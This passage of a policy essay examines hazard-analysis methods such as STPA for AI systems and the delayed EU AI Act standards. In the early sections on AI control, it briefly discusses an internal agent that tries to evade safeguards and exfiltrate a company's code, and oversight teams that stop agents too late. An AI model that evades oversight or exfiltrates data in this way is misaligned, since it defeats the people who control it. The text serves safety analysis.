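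In another 2023 paper, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to text-to-image products. They found hazards in the way models, users and development teams interacted, including social and ethical hazards that neither method was originally designed to find. In 2024, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon published STPA case studies of three types of machine learning system.

### Agents inside AI companies

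Mylius applied STPA to *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), in which Korbak and colleagues outline an argument that a company can safely use an AI agent for its own research. The danger is that the agent sends the company's code to outsiders, and the safeguards must work even if the agent tries to get around them. Mylius identified six losses and 18 hazards. For the demonstration, he focused on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and worked out loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

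In one scenario, security staff notice an attempt to send data out but delay shutting the agent down because managers want to finish urgent research and the staff lack the authority to overrule them. No test of the model could have revealed this problem. Other scenarios involve a software bug that nobody checks for and a human reviewer who makes the wrong judgement.

These findings are useful, but the test was easy. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so an analyst using almost any method could have added to it. Mylius worked from a published scenario rather than a real company's system, and he acknowledges that other systematic methods might lead to the same causes.

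His example also shows how much the analysis depends on the first step, listing the losses. All six of his losses fall on the company, such as damage to its reputation or lower productivity, although he notes that a full analysis could include other people's. Under the AI Act, the list would have to begin with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that started from its own losses could carry out every later step of STPA correctly and still never consider an injured patient. Commission staff criticised the international standards on AI risk for this same weakness.

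Carlucci and colleagues examined a coding agent that a developer uses internally. They modelled a generic company from public documents and applied STPA, STECA and FRAM to it. Analysts use STECA, which is related to STPA, to check whether a written plan makes clear who controls what. They use FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, to look for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in how people and machines work.

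For STECA, they combined companies' published safety frameworks, risk reports and the relevant laws into a single description of how a developer controls its agent. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in it. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on who and what has access
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising the assessments every quarter
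- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents

The documents also name someone who can extend a model's deployment but no one who can cut it back. These are gaps in the public record, and the companies may well have somebody for each task, but an outsider can't check. California's SB 53 requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries.

The STPA part contains eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match what the model can do. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has done harm. The stop command works, but it comes too late because the team needs approval first or the warning is still waiting in a queue.

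Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to identify four patterns in which safeguards weaken although none of them fails. In one, a company may replace its model overnight while its monitoring remains adjusted to the old one. In another, permissions, reviews and alarm thresholds all become a little looser over several months because the same pressure to work faster affects all of them.

FRAM has a serious limitation, which Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately avoids oversight. It also works best when analysts can watch real work, but Carlucci's team had only documents.

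They conclude that tests of the model alone would have produced none of these findings. That is plausible, since the findings concern the organisation around the model, but it compares their analysis only with model testing, not with another hazard analysis. They did not try FMEA or HAZOP on the same agent. They also deliberately did not rank their hazards, because public documents contain no data on how often anything goes wrong.

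Barrett and colleagues have written prompts to help analysts find AI-specific causes in STPA's fourth step. Their work so far covers a simple arrangement with one controller. It doesn't fully cover groups of AI agents or systems that change their own training, and they leave open whether their framework would apply to AI far more capable than today's.

### Can a language model do the analysis?

STPA is slow. According to Mylius, a trial at Google took two engineers five months of part-time work. They found defects, and knowing about these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial looked at the reliability of Google's services, not at injuries. Mylius suggests that AI could do more of the work, because the method divides the search into small, clearly defined tasks.

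Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool along these lines in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* A language model writes the content, while ordinary software controls the structure. Once the model has listed the controllers and their instructions, the software creates four empty slots for each instruction, one for each way it could be unsafe. The model must fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

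The tool was tested with models from five companies on three conventional systems: emergency braking for cars, an infusion pump and automatic landing for a drone. With identical settings, one model listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and another listed 183. None of the five models was among the newest at the time, so current models may be more capable than these figures suggest.

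Each instruction has at most four slots, so the model with 183 entries must have listed at least 46 instructions on average. For 45 entries, 12 instructions would have been enough. The software can ensure that a model considers all four possibilities for each instruction in its diagram, but not that the diagram includes every instruction. The longer list isn't necessarily better, because a model can split one problem into ten trivial entries. Tetteh and colleagues had no lists from human experts to compare with.

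The tool also analysed its own design, to test whether the analysis would arrive at eight rules for tools of this kind, such as keeping a record of every request to the model. The analysis covered all eight with a pair of strong models and three with a weaker pair.

I would not read much into the perfect score, because the instructions for that test already contained the eight rules. The weaker pair evidently did not just repeat them, since it covered none of the eight when it analysed the conventional systems with the same instructions, but the strong pair may have. On the tool itself, the weaker pair covered six of the eight rules when its instructions contained no rules, and only three with the full set. An earlier run had suggested that stronger instructions improved coverage, but Tetteh and colleagues report that this result disappeared when they repeated the test under stricter conditions.

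Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests meant to provoke flaws in safety analysis, such as invented standards or unjustified confidence, and graded the answers from 0 to 2. Adding 21 specific rules for writing an analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Specific instructions therefore seem to make a model's analysis more careful, though a carefully written analysis can still omit a fatal hazard.

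The experiments cost only tens of dollars in total, so companies will be tempted to use such tools widely. Carlucci and colleagues already used language models to suggest and group loss scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. A team would be safer writing its own list of scenarios first and then asking a model what is missing.

### How good is the evidence?

Two analysts can follow STPA correctly and produce different lists of hazards. Carlucci and colleagues say this applies to their own work, because deciding where a system ends or what counts as a controller takes judgement. Mylius found 18 hazards for an agent inside an AI company, while Carlucci and colleagues found eight for a similar agent. The two studies differ in scope, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the analysts.

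A proper test would give several teams the same system and compare their results. The comparison would be difficult because people describe the same hazard in different words. When Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses by different models, they found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement when they counted shared words than when they used software that compares meanings.

No method can show that its list is complete, but two teams can get a rough idea of what they have missed. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards there are, the total is

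24 / 0.6 = 40

Together the teams have listed 36, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. But both teams will probably miss an obscure hazard, so the true number is likely to be higher. This problem would be worse with two language models trained on much the same text.

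There is little evidence on which method finds the most hazards. Rismani et al. used FMEA and STPA on the same type of product, but Mylius, Carlucci et al. and Tetteh et al. did not compare STPA with another hazard-analysis method. Irigoyen et al. report more broadly that approaches to AI risk assessment often lack thorough testing in different organisations.

None of these studies checked an analysis against later incidents either. Hindsight makes it easy to overrate a method. An analyst who knows about Waymo's school-bus problem can write "the car moves off while children are crossing" as an unsafe control action and name the new predictions as its cause. It is much harder to know whether the same analyst would have written that in July 2025, before Waymo released the software. A company could test its method by dating its analysis, waiting for incidents and counting how many of their causes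 the analysis had already listed.

Supporters of STPA reply that its judgements can at least be audited. This is a good reply, because a doctor who looks at the control structure diagram for the insulin program could notice that nothing carries fasting orders to it. She would find this much harder to notice in a brainstormed list of hazards, which doesn't record how the team thought the ward worked. Mylius adds that the diagram makes an analysis easier to update, because a company can see which instructions a change affects.

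However, an audit helps only if the reviewer knows the ward and the company shows her the diagram. Mylius argues that a company can't be confident of having found all significant risks without a systematic method. He is probably right, but using a systematic method isn't enough to justify that confidence.

For now, a provider has good reason to use STPA or HAZOP to search for hazards in how people use an AI system. It would still need FMEA for any hardware, tests for the model's weaknesses, and numerical methods where it has data. The studies show that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems and find specific, believable hazards, but not that it finds more than a method that takes less work.

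### What counts as a "hazard"?

A provider that uses STPA also has to translate its results into the vocabulary of prEN 18228. The contents list of DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German edition of the draft, includes an annex table that goes from hazards through risk scenarios and hazardous situations to harms. An STPA analyst works in roughly the opposite direction, starting from the loss. The mapping below is the author's interpretation and has no official status.

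| STPA term | In the insulin example | Nearest term in prEN 18228 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | the patient is injured or dies | harm | an STPA loss can also be money or reputation |
| Hazard | the patient gets more insulin than he needs | hazardous situation | the same word has a different meaning in product safety |
| Unsafe control action | the program recommends a mealtime dose for a patient who will not eat | part of the risk scenario | STPA lists it separately from its causes |
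| Loss scenario | the fasting order does not reach the program, and the nurse does not check for food | the rest of the risk scenario | STPA ties it to an instruction or to how someone carries it out |
| no separate term | insulin can lower blood sugar to a dangerous level | hazard | STPA treats this as background knowledge |

In product safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm, so insulin in a locked cupboard is a hazard even when nobody is exposed to it. The STPA Handbook, as Mylius quotes it, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, so the locked-up insulin is not a hazard under that definition.

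OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI hazards" for potential dangers and "AI incidents" for events in which harm has occurred. Under these definitions, the hospital would presumably report an AI hazard if the nurse noticed the missing lunch just in time. The categories vary even within research on loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues classify the loss of human control over a company's code as a loss, whereas Barrett and colleagues describe a more common view in which losing control is a hazardous state that may lead to harm.

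The difference affects what a company records. A related European draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has a heading for events that support the analysis of hazardous situations. A company that files its STPA hazards under "hazard" may therefore overlook the ones it needs when deciding what to log.

The definition of "hazard" can also affect whether a system passes, because Article 9 of the AI Act requires the residual risk of each hazard to be acceptable. The insulin company might accept at most one serious injury a year per 10,000 patients from any one hazard, and know of four causes of an overdose that each injure one patient in 20,000 a year. If it records them as four hazards, each is acceptable. If it records a single hazard in STPA's sense, "the patient gets more insulin than he needs", the four add up to one injury in 5,000, and the company has to reduce the risk.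 The Act's separate test of overall residual risk should expose this combined risk, but the company sets the criterion for that test too. It should therefore define "hazard" before it sets the limit.

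## Why are the European standards late?

A provider that has chosen a method and defined its hazards still can't be sure that its analysis will satisfy the AI Act, because prEN 18228, the standard that should settle this, is unfinished. Most of the other standards that the Commission requested are unfinished too.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards in ten areas |
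| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission issues a revised request |
| 31 August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force and postpones the high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | The first standard gains legal effect |
| 28 February 2027 | The revised request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
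| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

(The European Parliament's timeline says that the legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus on 29 May 2026. The Official Journal dates it 8 July, and a text from the Council of the European Union (2026) records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.)

### A timetable that was always short

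In its first request, the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months to write standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It estimates that a new standard takes six years on average, more than three times as long.

The AI Act was also still a proposal in May 2023. Legislators published the final text in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline, and the Commission took almost another year to update the request to match. The new version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), came two years after the work began. It added the Act's definition of risk, which had caused trouble during drafting.

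The revised request left 69 days until the new deadline. It also gave CEN and CENELEC two months from notification to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could be submitted only eight days before the standards were due. The European Commission already knew of "significant delays" from a report in September 2024, and is unlikely to have expected the standards for all ten areas to be finished by the end of August.

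The iTeh Standards catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18228, a month after the Commission's request expires. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the Commission would probably want to extend this one first to avoid a dispute about the standard's status.

### The first finished standard

EN 18286 sets out how providers should run a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. They had published it by 30 July, the date of their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Parliament's timeline gives October as the publication date, but that is when the Official Journal cited the standard. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital rules, identifies the citation as Implementing Decision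 2026/2274, which it says applied from 14 October.

A provider gains the presumption of conformity only once the standard is cited. On 23 July, almost 12 weeks before the citation, the British standards body BSI advertised the standard as "providing presumption of conformity" in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

The contents list of the October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards reproduces, includes staff competence, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex covers consultation on fundamental rights. These procedures support a hazard analysis but don't replace it. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a rejected applicant complains that it marks people down for gaps in employment, which affects many mothers. A good quality system makes sure someone records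 the complaint and passes it to the right engineer. The engineer still has to decide what the hazard is, how many applicants it affects and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The search for hazards falls under Article 9, and the Commission requested a separate standard for it. EN 18286 supports Article 17, so following that standard gives a provider no presumption that its search for hazards was adequate. The European Parliament described every other standard in the request as still under development in October 2026.

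### What took so long?

EN 18286 took just under 38 months from the first request to adoption, about half the Commission's six-year average. It was still more than a year late. An unrealistic deadline therefore explains part of the delay, but the committee also had internal difficulties.

The Commission's final legal check was not the main cause of the delay. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026, so the Commission took about three months to cite it, out of nearly 41 months since the first request. Nine other areas had no finished standard to check, so the final check can't explain their delay. Commission staff also follow the drafting, however, and their objections can cause delays earlier.

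Reaching consensus takes a long time because JTC 21's drafts go to the national standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, for comment. After the first draft of EN 18286 failed this stage in January 2026, it took about five months to revise it and complete the final vote, which closed on 11 June. Drafts can also wait for a ballot after the experts agree. When EN 18286 went out for comment, a draft on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached consensus but was still several weeks from its ballot, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

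The drafts also depend on one another. The Commission wants them to use common terms and form a single system. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 referred readers to Annex F of prEN 18228, then only a working draft, for more on fundamental rights. In the version of prEN 18228 later released for comment, Annex C deals with how protection varies between rights. A change in one document can therefore require editors to revisit several others.

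Measurement is probably the hardest problem. The request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but it also ties the standards to accepted good practice, which it says need not include experimental research. In a young field, the only available test may still be experimental.

Accuracy shows the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 are suitable. A program that rejects everybody is right about 950 of them, or 95%. A second program finds 40 of the suitable applicants and wrongly recommends 60 others. It makes

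10 + 60 = 70

mistakes, so it is right only 93% of the time, although it is the only one of the two that is any use. The Commission anticipated this. Its request warns against confusing accuracy with "statistical accuracy", which it calls one of several possible measures. The committee then has to say how a provider should choose among the measures, for recruitment software as well as medical devices.

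EN 18286 may have been the first standard finished because it needs the least measurement. Its drafters could compare their text with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and the draft has an annex that matches the two clause by clause. For risk management, Commission staff had rejected the existing AI standards as a basis. JTC 21 could borrow the structure of ISO 14971, the medical device standard, but it had to work out largely by itself how to treat fundamental rights, and critics dispute whether a committee should set criteria for those rights at all.

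There is less evidence that a shortage of experts caused the delay. The work needs an unusual mix of experts because the request covers cybersecurity, product safety, data protection and fundamental rights. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on the last two, which suggests it did not assume they already had it. But this does not show how many months a shortage of experts added.

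### Faster procedures

In 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let AI standards skip the formal vote if their drafts pass the comment stage. EN 18286 didn't qualify because it did not pass that stage. Skipping the vote would save a qualifying draft some months, which matters because the legal duties begin in December 2027.

The objection is that the second vote lets national bodies check what became of their comments. They rejected the first draft of EN 18286 and approved the committee's revision. If the first draft had narrowly passed, CEN and CENELEC could have published it with most of the same faults. The Commission gives a related reason for caution in its request. It wants public authorities involved at every stage so that nobody has to object to a standard or change it after publication.

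A small company might reasonably prefer an imperfect standard to none, since the committee can correct it in the next edition. This works if the outstanding comments concern wording or test reports, but comments about how much discrimination a provider may accept are better resolved before publication, because companies will design products around the first edition and resist changing them for the second.

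### Who sits on the committee?

Denmark's standards body runs JTC 21's secretariat. National bodies send experts to the committee, and only they vote on the result. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part in the drafting through European organisations, some of which the EU helps to fund. CEN-CENELEC report that one of these organisations, the consumer body ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection.

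The public knows much less about the individual experts and their employers. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. Her inquiry was one of three on AI open in the spring of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She addressed her November request for more transparency to the Commission because her powers cover EU institutions, whereas CEN and CENELEC are private associations.

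The revised request already gives the Commission some leverage, because it requires CEN and CENELEC to report every three months and explain each time how they have helped small companies and civil society participate effectively. If the Commission published those reports with a list of the experts' employers, outsiders could check whether companies that sell high-risk systems dominate the drafting of the hazard analysis rules. There is little reason to conceal who employs the experts, even though confidential drafting might make it easier for them to compromise.

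Businesses and their advisers have complained more about time. The law firm commentary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) says missing guidance and standards were making the original August 2026 deadline unrealistic for many companies. Civil society groups and industry therefore both have reason to want a better process, but a more open one may be slower.

### Choosing a method without a standard

Suppose the recruitment company was planning its hazard analysis in early 2025, to be ready for August 2026. It could have used ISO/IEC 23894, which was already available, but Commission staff had judged it unsuitable for the Act. It could have adapted ISO 14971 by adding discrimination and loss of privacy to the harms. That turned out to be the better guess, because prEN 18228 has much the same structure as ISO 14971. The company could also have waited, at the risk of having no analysis when the duties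 began.

Waiting for the standard is still risky under the new dates. If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18228 on 30 March 2027, and the Commission again takes three months to cite it, the presumption becomes available in early July. The recruitment company would then have five months until its duties begin. Two Google engineers working part-time took about that long for their trial of STPA, and the company would also have to test its program and fix any problems it found.

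A provider can reduce the risk by starting with work that it will need under almost any standard. A description of who uses the program, a list of ways it could harm applicants, and test data that cover different groups should remain useful. The provider should keep the acceptance criteria and the layout of the file easier to change, because the final text is most likely to differ from the draft on those points. It should still write down provisional criteria before testing, or it may be tempted to choose limits that its program already meets.

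The Commission's guidance will also come late. The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on plans for monitoring AI systems after sale, three months before the first duties begin. Guidelines on combining the Act with existing product laws are due by 1 August 2027.

### Machinery leaves the main regime

The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, legislators rely on each sector's law to include similar requirements, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

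The European Parliament and Council's stated reason for this transfer was to avoid overlaps between the Act and the machinery regulation, not that standards were late. Without the transfer, the company that makes the robot arm from the first section might have needed one assessment for the AI system that detects people and another for the whole machine. EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, expects a single assessment to be enough in principle, according to its article *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

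The Commission has until August 2028 to bring matching requirements into the machinery regulation. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, a manufacturer can use those written for the AI Act. Under the new provision, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a system that follows the relevant AI Act standards is presumed to meet the machinery regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.

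This stopgap currently contains almost nothing. The Official Journal has cited only EN 18286, which doesn't cover how the robot arm's manufacturer should analyse a camera that fails to detect a technician. The Commission has not yet added the requirements that the presumption is mainly meant to cover. EUROGIP confirms that no harmonised machinery standard on AI exists, but notes that the regulation's existing safety requirements still apply. From January 2027, these include the duty to assess hazards from machines that learn.

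The manufacturer may therefore have to revise its analysis twice, first to fit prEN 18228 and later to fit a machinery standard. The two standards could differ on what counts as harm. For example, the camera that stops the arm could also record how long each worker stands idle. An analyst using prEN 18228 would have to consider the workers' privacy, but machinery law is mainly about health and safety. The Commission must take the Act's objectives into account, including fundamental rights, but nobody knows yet how far the final requirements will reflect them.

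Civil society groups have criticised industry's influence over these changes. Siemens was among the main supporters of excluding machinery from the Act, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, which relies on Politico. EU Ombudsman Anjinho is examining whether the Commission dealt properly with possible conflicts of interest when it appointed the chair of Siemens' supervisory board as its envoy for industrial AI. The Commission has defended the appointment, saying the envoy's report will be public. Siemens' lobbying is a good reason to compare the new machinery requirements closely with Article 9, though it doesn't make the argument about duplicate assessments wrong.

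### Should the duties have waited?

The argument for postponement is that companies and authorities were not ready. The standards were missing, and several countries had been slow to set up the bodies that supervise the Act and assess products under it. In a recital to the Digital Omnibus, the legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. Large companies could have paid lawyers and safety engineers to interpret Article 9, while small ones might have bought a template and filled it in. Regulators would have received thousands of analyses with no agreed basis for comparing them.

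But following a standard is voluntary, and Article 9 is clear enough for a provider to begin. The recruitment company doesn't need prEN 18228 to ask whether its program treats mothers unfairly. Postponement also has a cost that doesn't appear in a company's accounts. In the earlier example of the emergency-call software, one protective measure prevented five missed calls a year among people with a particular accent. If the company adds it only because Article 9 requires an analysis, a delay of 16 months means

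5 × 16/12 ≈ 6.7

more missed calls, or about one death if one in five is fatal.

Some products will be exempt for much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems used by public authorities. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that having one unit on the market is enough to exempt other units of the same design. If the recruitment company sells a single copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that design for years without a hazard analysis under Article 9. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to qualify for this exemption.

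It also sets an awkward precedent. Companies that must obey the rules help to write the standards, and legislators have now shown that they will postpone the rules if the standards are late. There is no evidence that anyone delayed the drafting on purpose, and plenty of companies would rather have certainty. Legislators did at least fix the new dates without making them depend on the standards. If prEN 18228 is late again, the duties will still begin in December 2027 unless legislators change the law a second time. (The Commission can also write common specifications, which are its own substitute for missing standards.)

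The case for delay is strongest for products that need an outside assessment, because a manufacturer can't sell them if no qualified assessor exists. It is much weaker for the hazard analysis. Legislators could have required providers to search for hazards and record them from August 2026, and postponed only the formal assessment. Regulators would have had to be lenient about format at first, but companies would have begun looking for hazards 16 months earlier.

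## Can requirements outlast the methods they were written for?

EN 18286, the quality management standard, was cited in the Official Journal nearly 41 months after the Commission's first request. The Commission sent that request in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. A measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives some idea of how far models advanced in the meantime.

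METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model completes it only half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 16 hours or more. That is at least

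16 × 60 / 3.5 ≈ 274

times as long. The later figure lies at the limit of METR's test suite, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how much larger the true ratio is.

The time horizon measures capability, so a model with a horizon 274 times as long isn't 274 times as dangerous, and the figure doesn't measure how often an X-ray program misses a collapsed lung. But a longer horizon can undermine the assumptions in a hazard analysis. In 2023, an analyst could often assume that a person would read each answer before acting on it. That assumption may fail when someone gives an agent two days' work and sees only the finished result.

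Some requirements age more slowly. A switch that cuts the power when a technician opens the gate protects her equally well from an old robot arm and one with the latest AI. How long a requirement lasts depends largely on what it specifies and what it leaves open.

### One requirement in three forms

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules that prescribe a technique, rules that prescribe a result, and rules that make companies plan how to control their own risks. An invented example shows how each type ages. A company sells a program that advises a town's benefits officers. An officer asks whether a family qualifies for housing support, the program answers, and the officer decides. A wrong "no" could cost the family its home. A legislator could require a hazard analysis in any of these forms:

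- **Technique:** the provider must carry out an FMEA and test the program on a particular set of 500 questions, with at most 3% wrong answers.
- **Result:** the provider's analysis must show that at most 3% of the program's answers are wrong.
- **Process:** the provider must search for ways the program could deprive people of support, set a limit for each risk, test against it, and repeat the work after any significant change.

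Now suppose the 500 questions leak onto the internet and the next model learns 300 of them by heart. It still gets 5% of unfamiliar questions wrong, which means about 10 of the remaining 200. Its measured error rate is

10/500 = 2%

so it passes a test that it should fail. Under the technique rule, the provider has to keep using this test until the legislator replaces it. The other two rules allow a new test. A careful provider would write one, but a careless provider could keep the old test and its flattering score.

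Next, the company turns the program into an agent that requests documents, updates records and suspends payments by itself. Each claim now takes about 20 steps. If 1% of steps go wrong, independently of one another,

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of claims contain at least one mistake. An inspector who treated each step as an "answer" would find an error rate of 1% and pass the agent.

The legislator could avoid this by writing the result rule in terms of harm, for example that at most one eligible family in 1,000 may wrongly lose support. That limit would apply to chatbots, agents and even human officers, but it is much harder to check. To be 95% confident that the limit was met, an inspector would have to re-examine about 3,000 eligible families' claims and find no wrongful losses.

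| Rule | After the questions leak | After the program becomes an agent | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | forces the provider to use a bad test | covers answers but not actions | whether the provider followed the steps |
| Result, in wrong answers | allows a better test | measures the wrong thing | a score |
| Result, in families harmed | unaffected | still applies | the harm itself, at considerable expense |
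| Process | allows a better test | calls for a new analysis | the file, and with more effort the work behind it |

An inspector can check a fixed requirement fairly easily, but the requirement becomes outdated. An open requirement lasts longer but makes it easier for the provider to appear to comply without doing the work. For the agent, a provider could change "chatbot" to "agent" throughout its old analysis, add a new date and claim to have repeated the analysis.

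Coglianese and Lazer consider planning rules most suitable where companies differ greatly and results are hard for regulators to measure. High-risk AI fits that description well, which helps explain why Article 9 prescribes a process. But a regulator that can't measure results will also struggle to tell whether the planning helped.

### Do process rules reduce harm?

Nobody can answer this yet for the AI Act, because its high-risk duties do not apply yet. Other industries have had such rules for decades, and researchers have compared companies that were required to plan with companies that were not.

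Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied laws in 14 US states that required factories to plan how they would prevent pollution. Using data on just over 31,000 factories, she found that factories under these laws reduced their releases of toxic chemicals more than other factories did, but the difference lasted only about six years. A plausible explanation is that managers made the cheap improvements first and found fewer in later plans.

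This is fairly good evidence that compulsory planning can change what companies do. But the factories reported their own releases, and the states that passed such laws may have differed from the others in ways the study couldn't fully account for. Pollution is also easier to measure than discrimination or the wrongful loss of housing support, so a factory manager can see whether the plan is working.

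A study of workplace safety gives a better idea of when required planning becomes mere paperwork. California requires employers to have a written programme for finding and correcting hazards, investigating injuries and training staff. In *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, Mendeloff and colleagues (2012) found that injury rates fell by more than 20% in the two years after inspectors penalised an employer for a specific failure, such as not training workers or not investigating injuries. They found no comparable improvement when inspectors penalised an employer only for lacking the written document.

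Some of that 20% may be chance, since inspectors often visit workplaces after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better anyway. But chance would not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of penalty. For the benefits program, that difference suggests that an authority should do more than ask whether a risk management file exists. It could pick one hazard from the file and ask an engineer to show the test, the result and the change that followed.

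The wider evidence is weaker. *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management System Interventions* (Robson et al., 2007) reviewed research on the systems that companies use to manage safety at work and found too few good studies to recommend for or against them. A legislator therefore has some reason to expect process rules to reduce harm when inspectors check companies' practices as well as their documents, but little reason to expect this from the documents alone.

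### Who can change a rule, and how fast?

Even a process rule needs specific content somewhere, such as which tests count as good practice. Legislators can delegate updates to that content, and the ways of doing so differ in speed and in who has control.

| Tool | Who can change it | How fast | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art clause | nobody directly; it follows accepted practice | continuously | certainty, until an authority or court decides |
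| Voluntary framework, such as NIST's | the body that publishes it | months to years | legal force |
| Undated reference to a standard | the standards body | with each new edition | public control over a legal duty |
| Technical or publicly available specification | a standards committee | usually faster than a full standard | broad agreement, and in the EU the presumption of conformity |
| Common specification | the Commission, with the member states | no fixed time | some outside expertise and participation |
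| Delegated act | the Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | several months or more | a full legislative debate |
| Code of practice | the AI Office and those it invites to draft | about nine months for the first Code | the presumption of conformity |
| Safety case | the company, sometimes with a regulator's approval | whenever the system changes | a common yardstick |

State-of-the-art clauses adapt fastest because nobody has to amend them. Germany's nuclear law, for example, required precautions in line with the state of science and technology but did not specify them. In 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld this clause in a case about the planned fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, partly because fixed rules could hold back both technical progress and the protection of people's rights.

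The court also described a drawback of such clauses. If a law refers to the generally recognised rules of technology, an authority can simply find out what most practitioners do, but if it refers to the state of the art, the authority has to take a position in the experts' disputes. Article 8 of the AI Act combines the two ideas in the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art". An authority could start with common practice, but that is little help when engineers have used a type of agent for only six months and no practice is common yet.

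The clause also can't settle questions outside engineering. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or intrusion on privacy. He expects standards bodies and regulators to work out measures and acceptable levels over time. Better tests may show that the benefits program wrongly refuses 2% of eligible single parents, but they can't establish whether 2% is acceptable.

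### Voluntary frameworks and moving references

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage, and the search for hazards falls mostly under "map". Companies may use as much of the framework as they like. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that covers 12 risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and help with building weapons. NIST added the profile without revising the framework, and in much less time than the EU needed for its first AI standard.

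NIST can move faster partly because its framework is voluntary. It consults widely but doesn't need a vote of national bodies. It also answers to the US government, and in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A company that used the framework as its checklist could therefore lose a hazard from its analysis because of a change of government, though it could keep the hazard on its own list.

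A voluntary document can gain legal force if a law refers to it. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives some companies a defence if they follow the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile. This reference is undated, so when NIST issues a new edition, the condition for the defence changes without a vote in Texas. A dated reference specifies one edition, so a company knows which text applies, but the law continues to refer to that edition even after experts have abandoned it.

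In the EU, the Official Journal cites a particular edition of each harmonised standard. If CEN and CENELEC revise EN 18286, a company that follows the revision gains no presumption of conformity from it until the Commission cites the new edition. The Commission has also generally wanted harmonised standards to use dated references to other documents, since an undated reference would let a committee change the content after the Commission had checked it. This approach keeps each edition under public control but delays the legal effect of revisions.

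Standards bodies can also put a new testing method into a technical specification or a publicly available specification while practice is still developing. These documents aren't always quick to produce, as with ISO/IEC TS 22440. Under current EU law, they can't give a provider the presumption of conformity, so a small company may prefer to wait for the full standard.

### What the Commission can write itself

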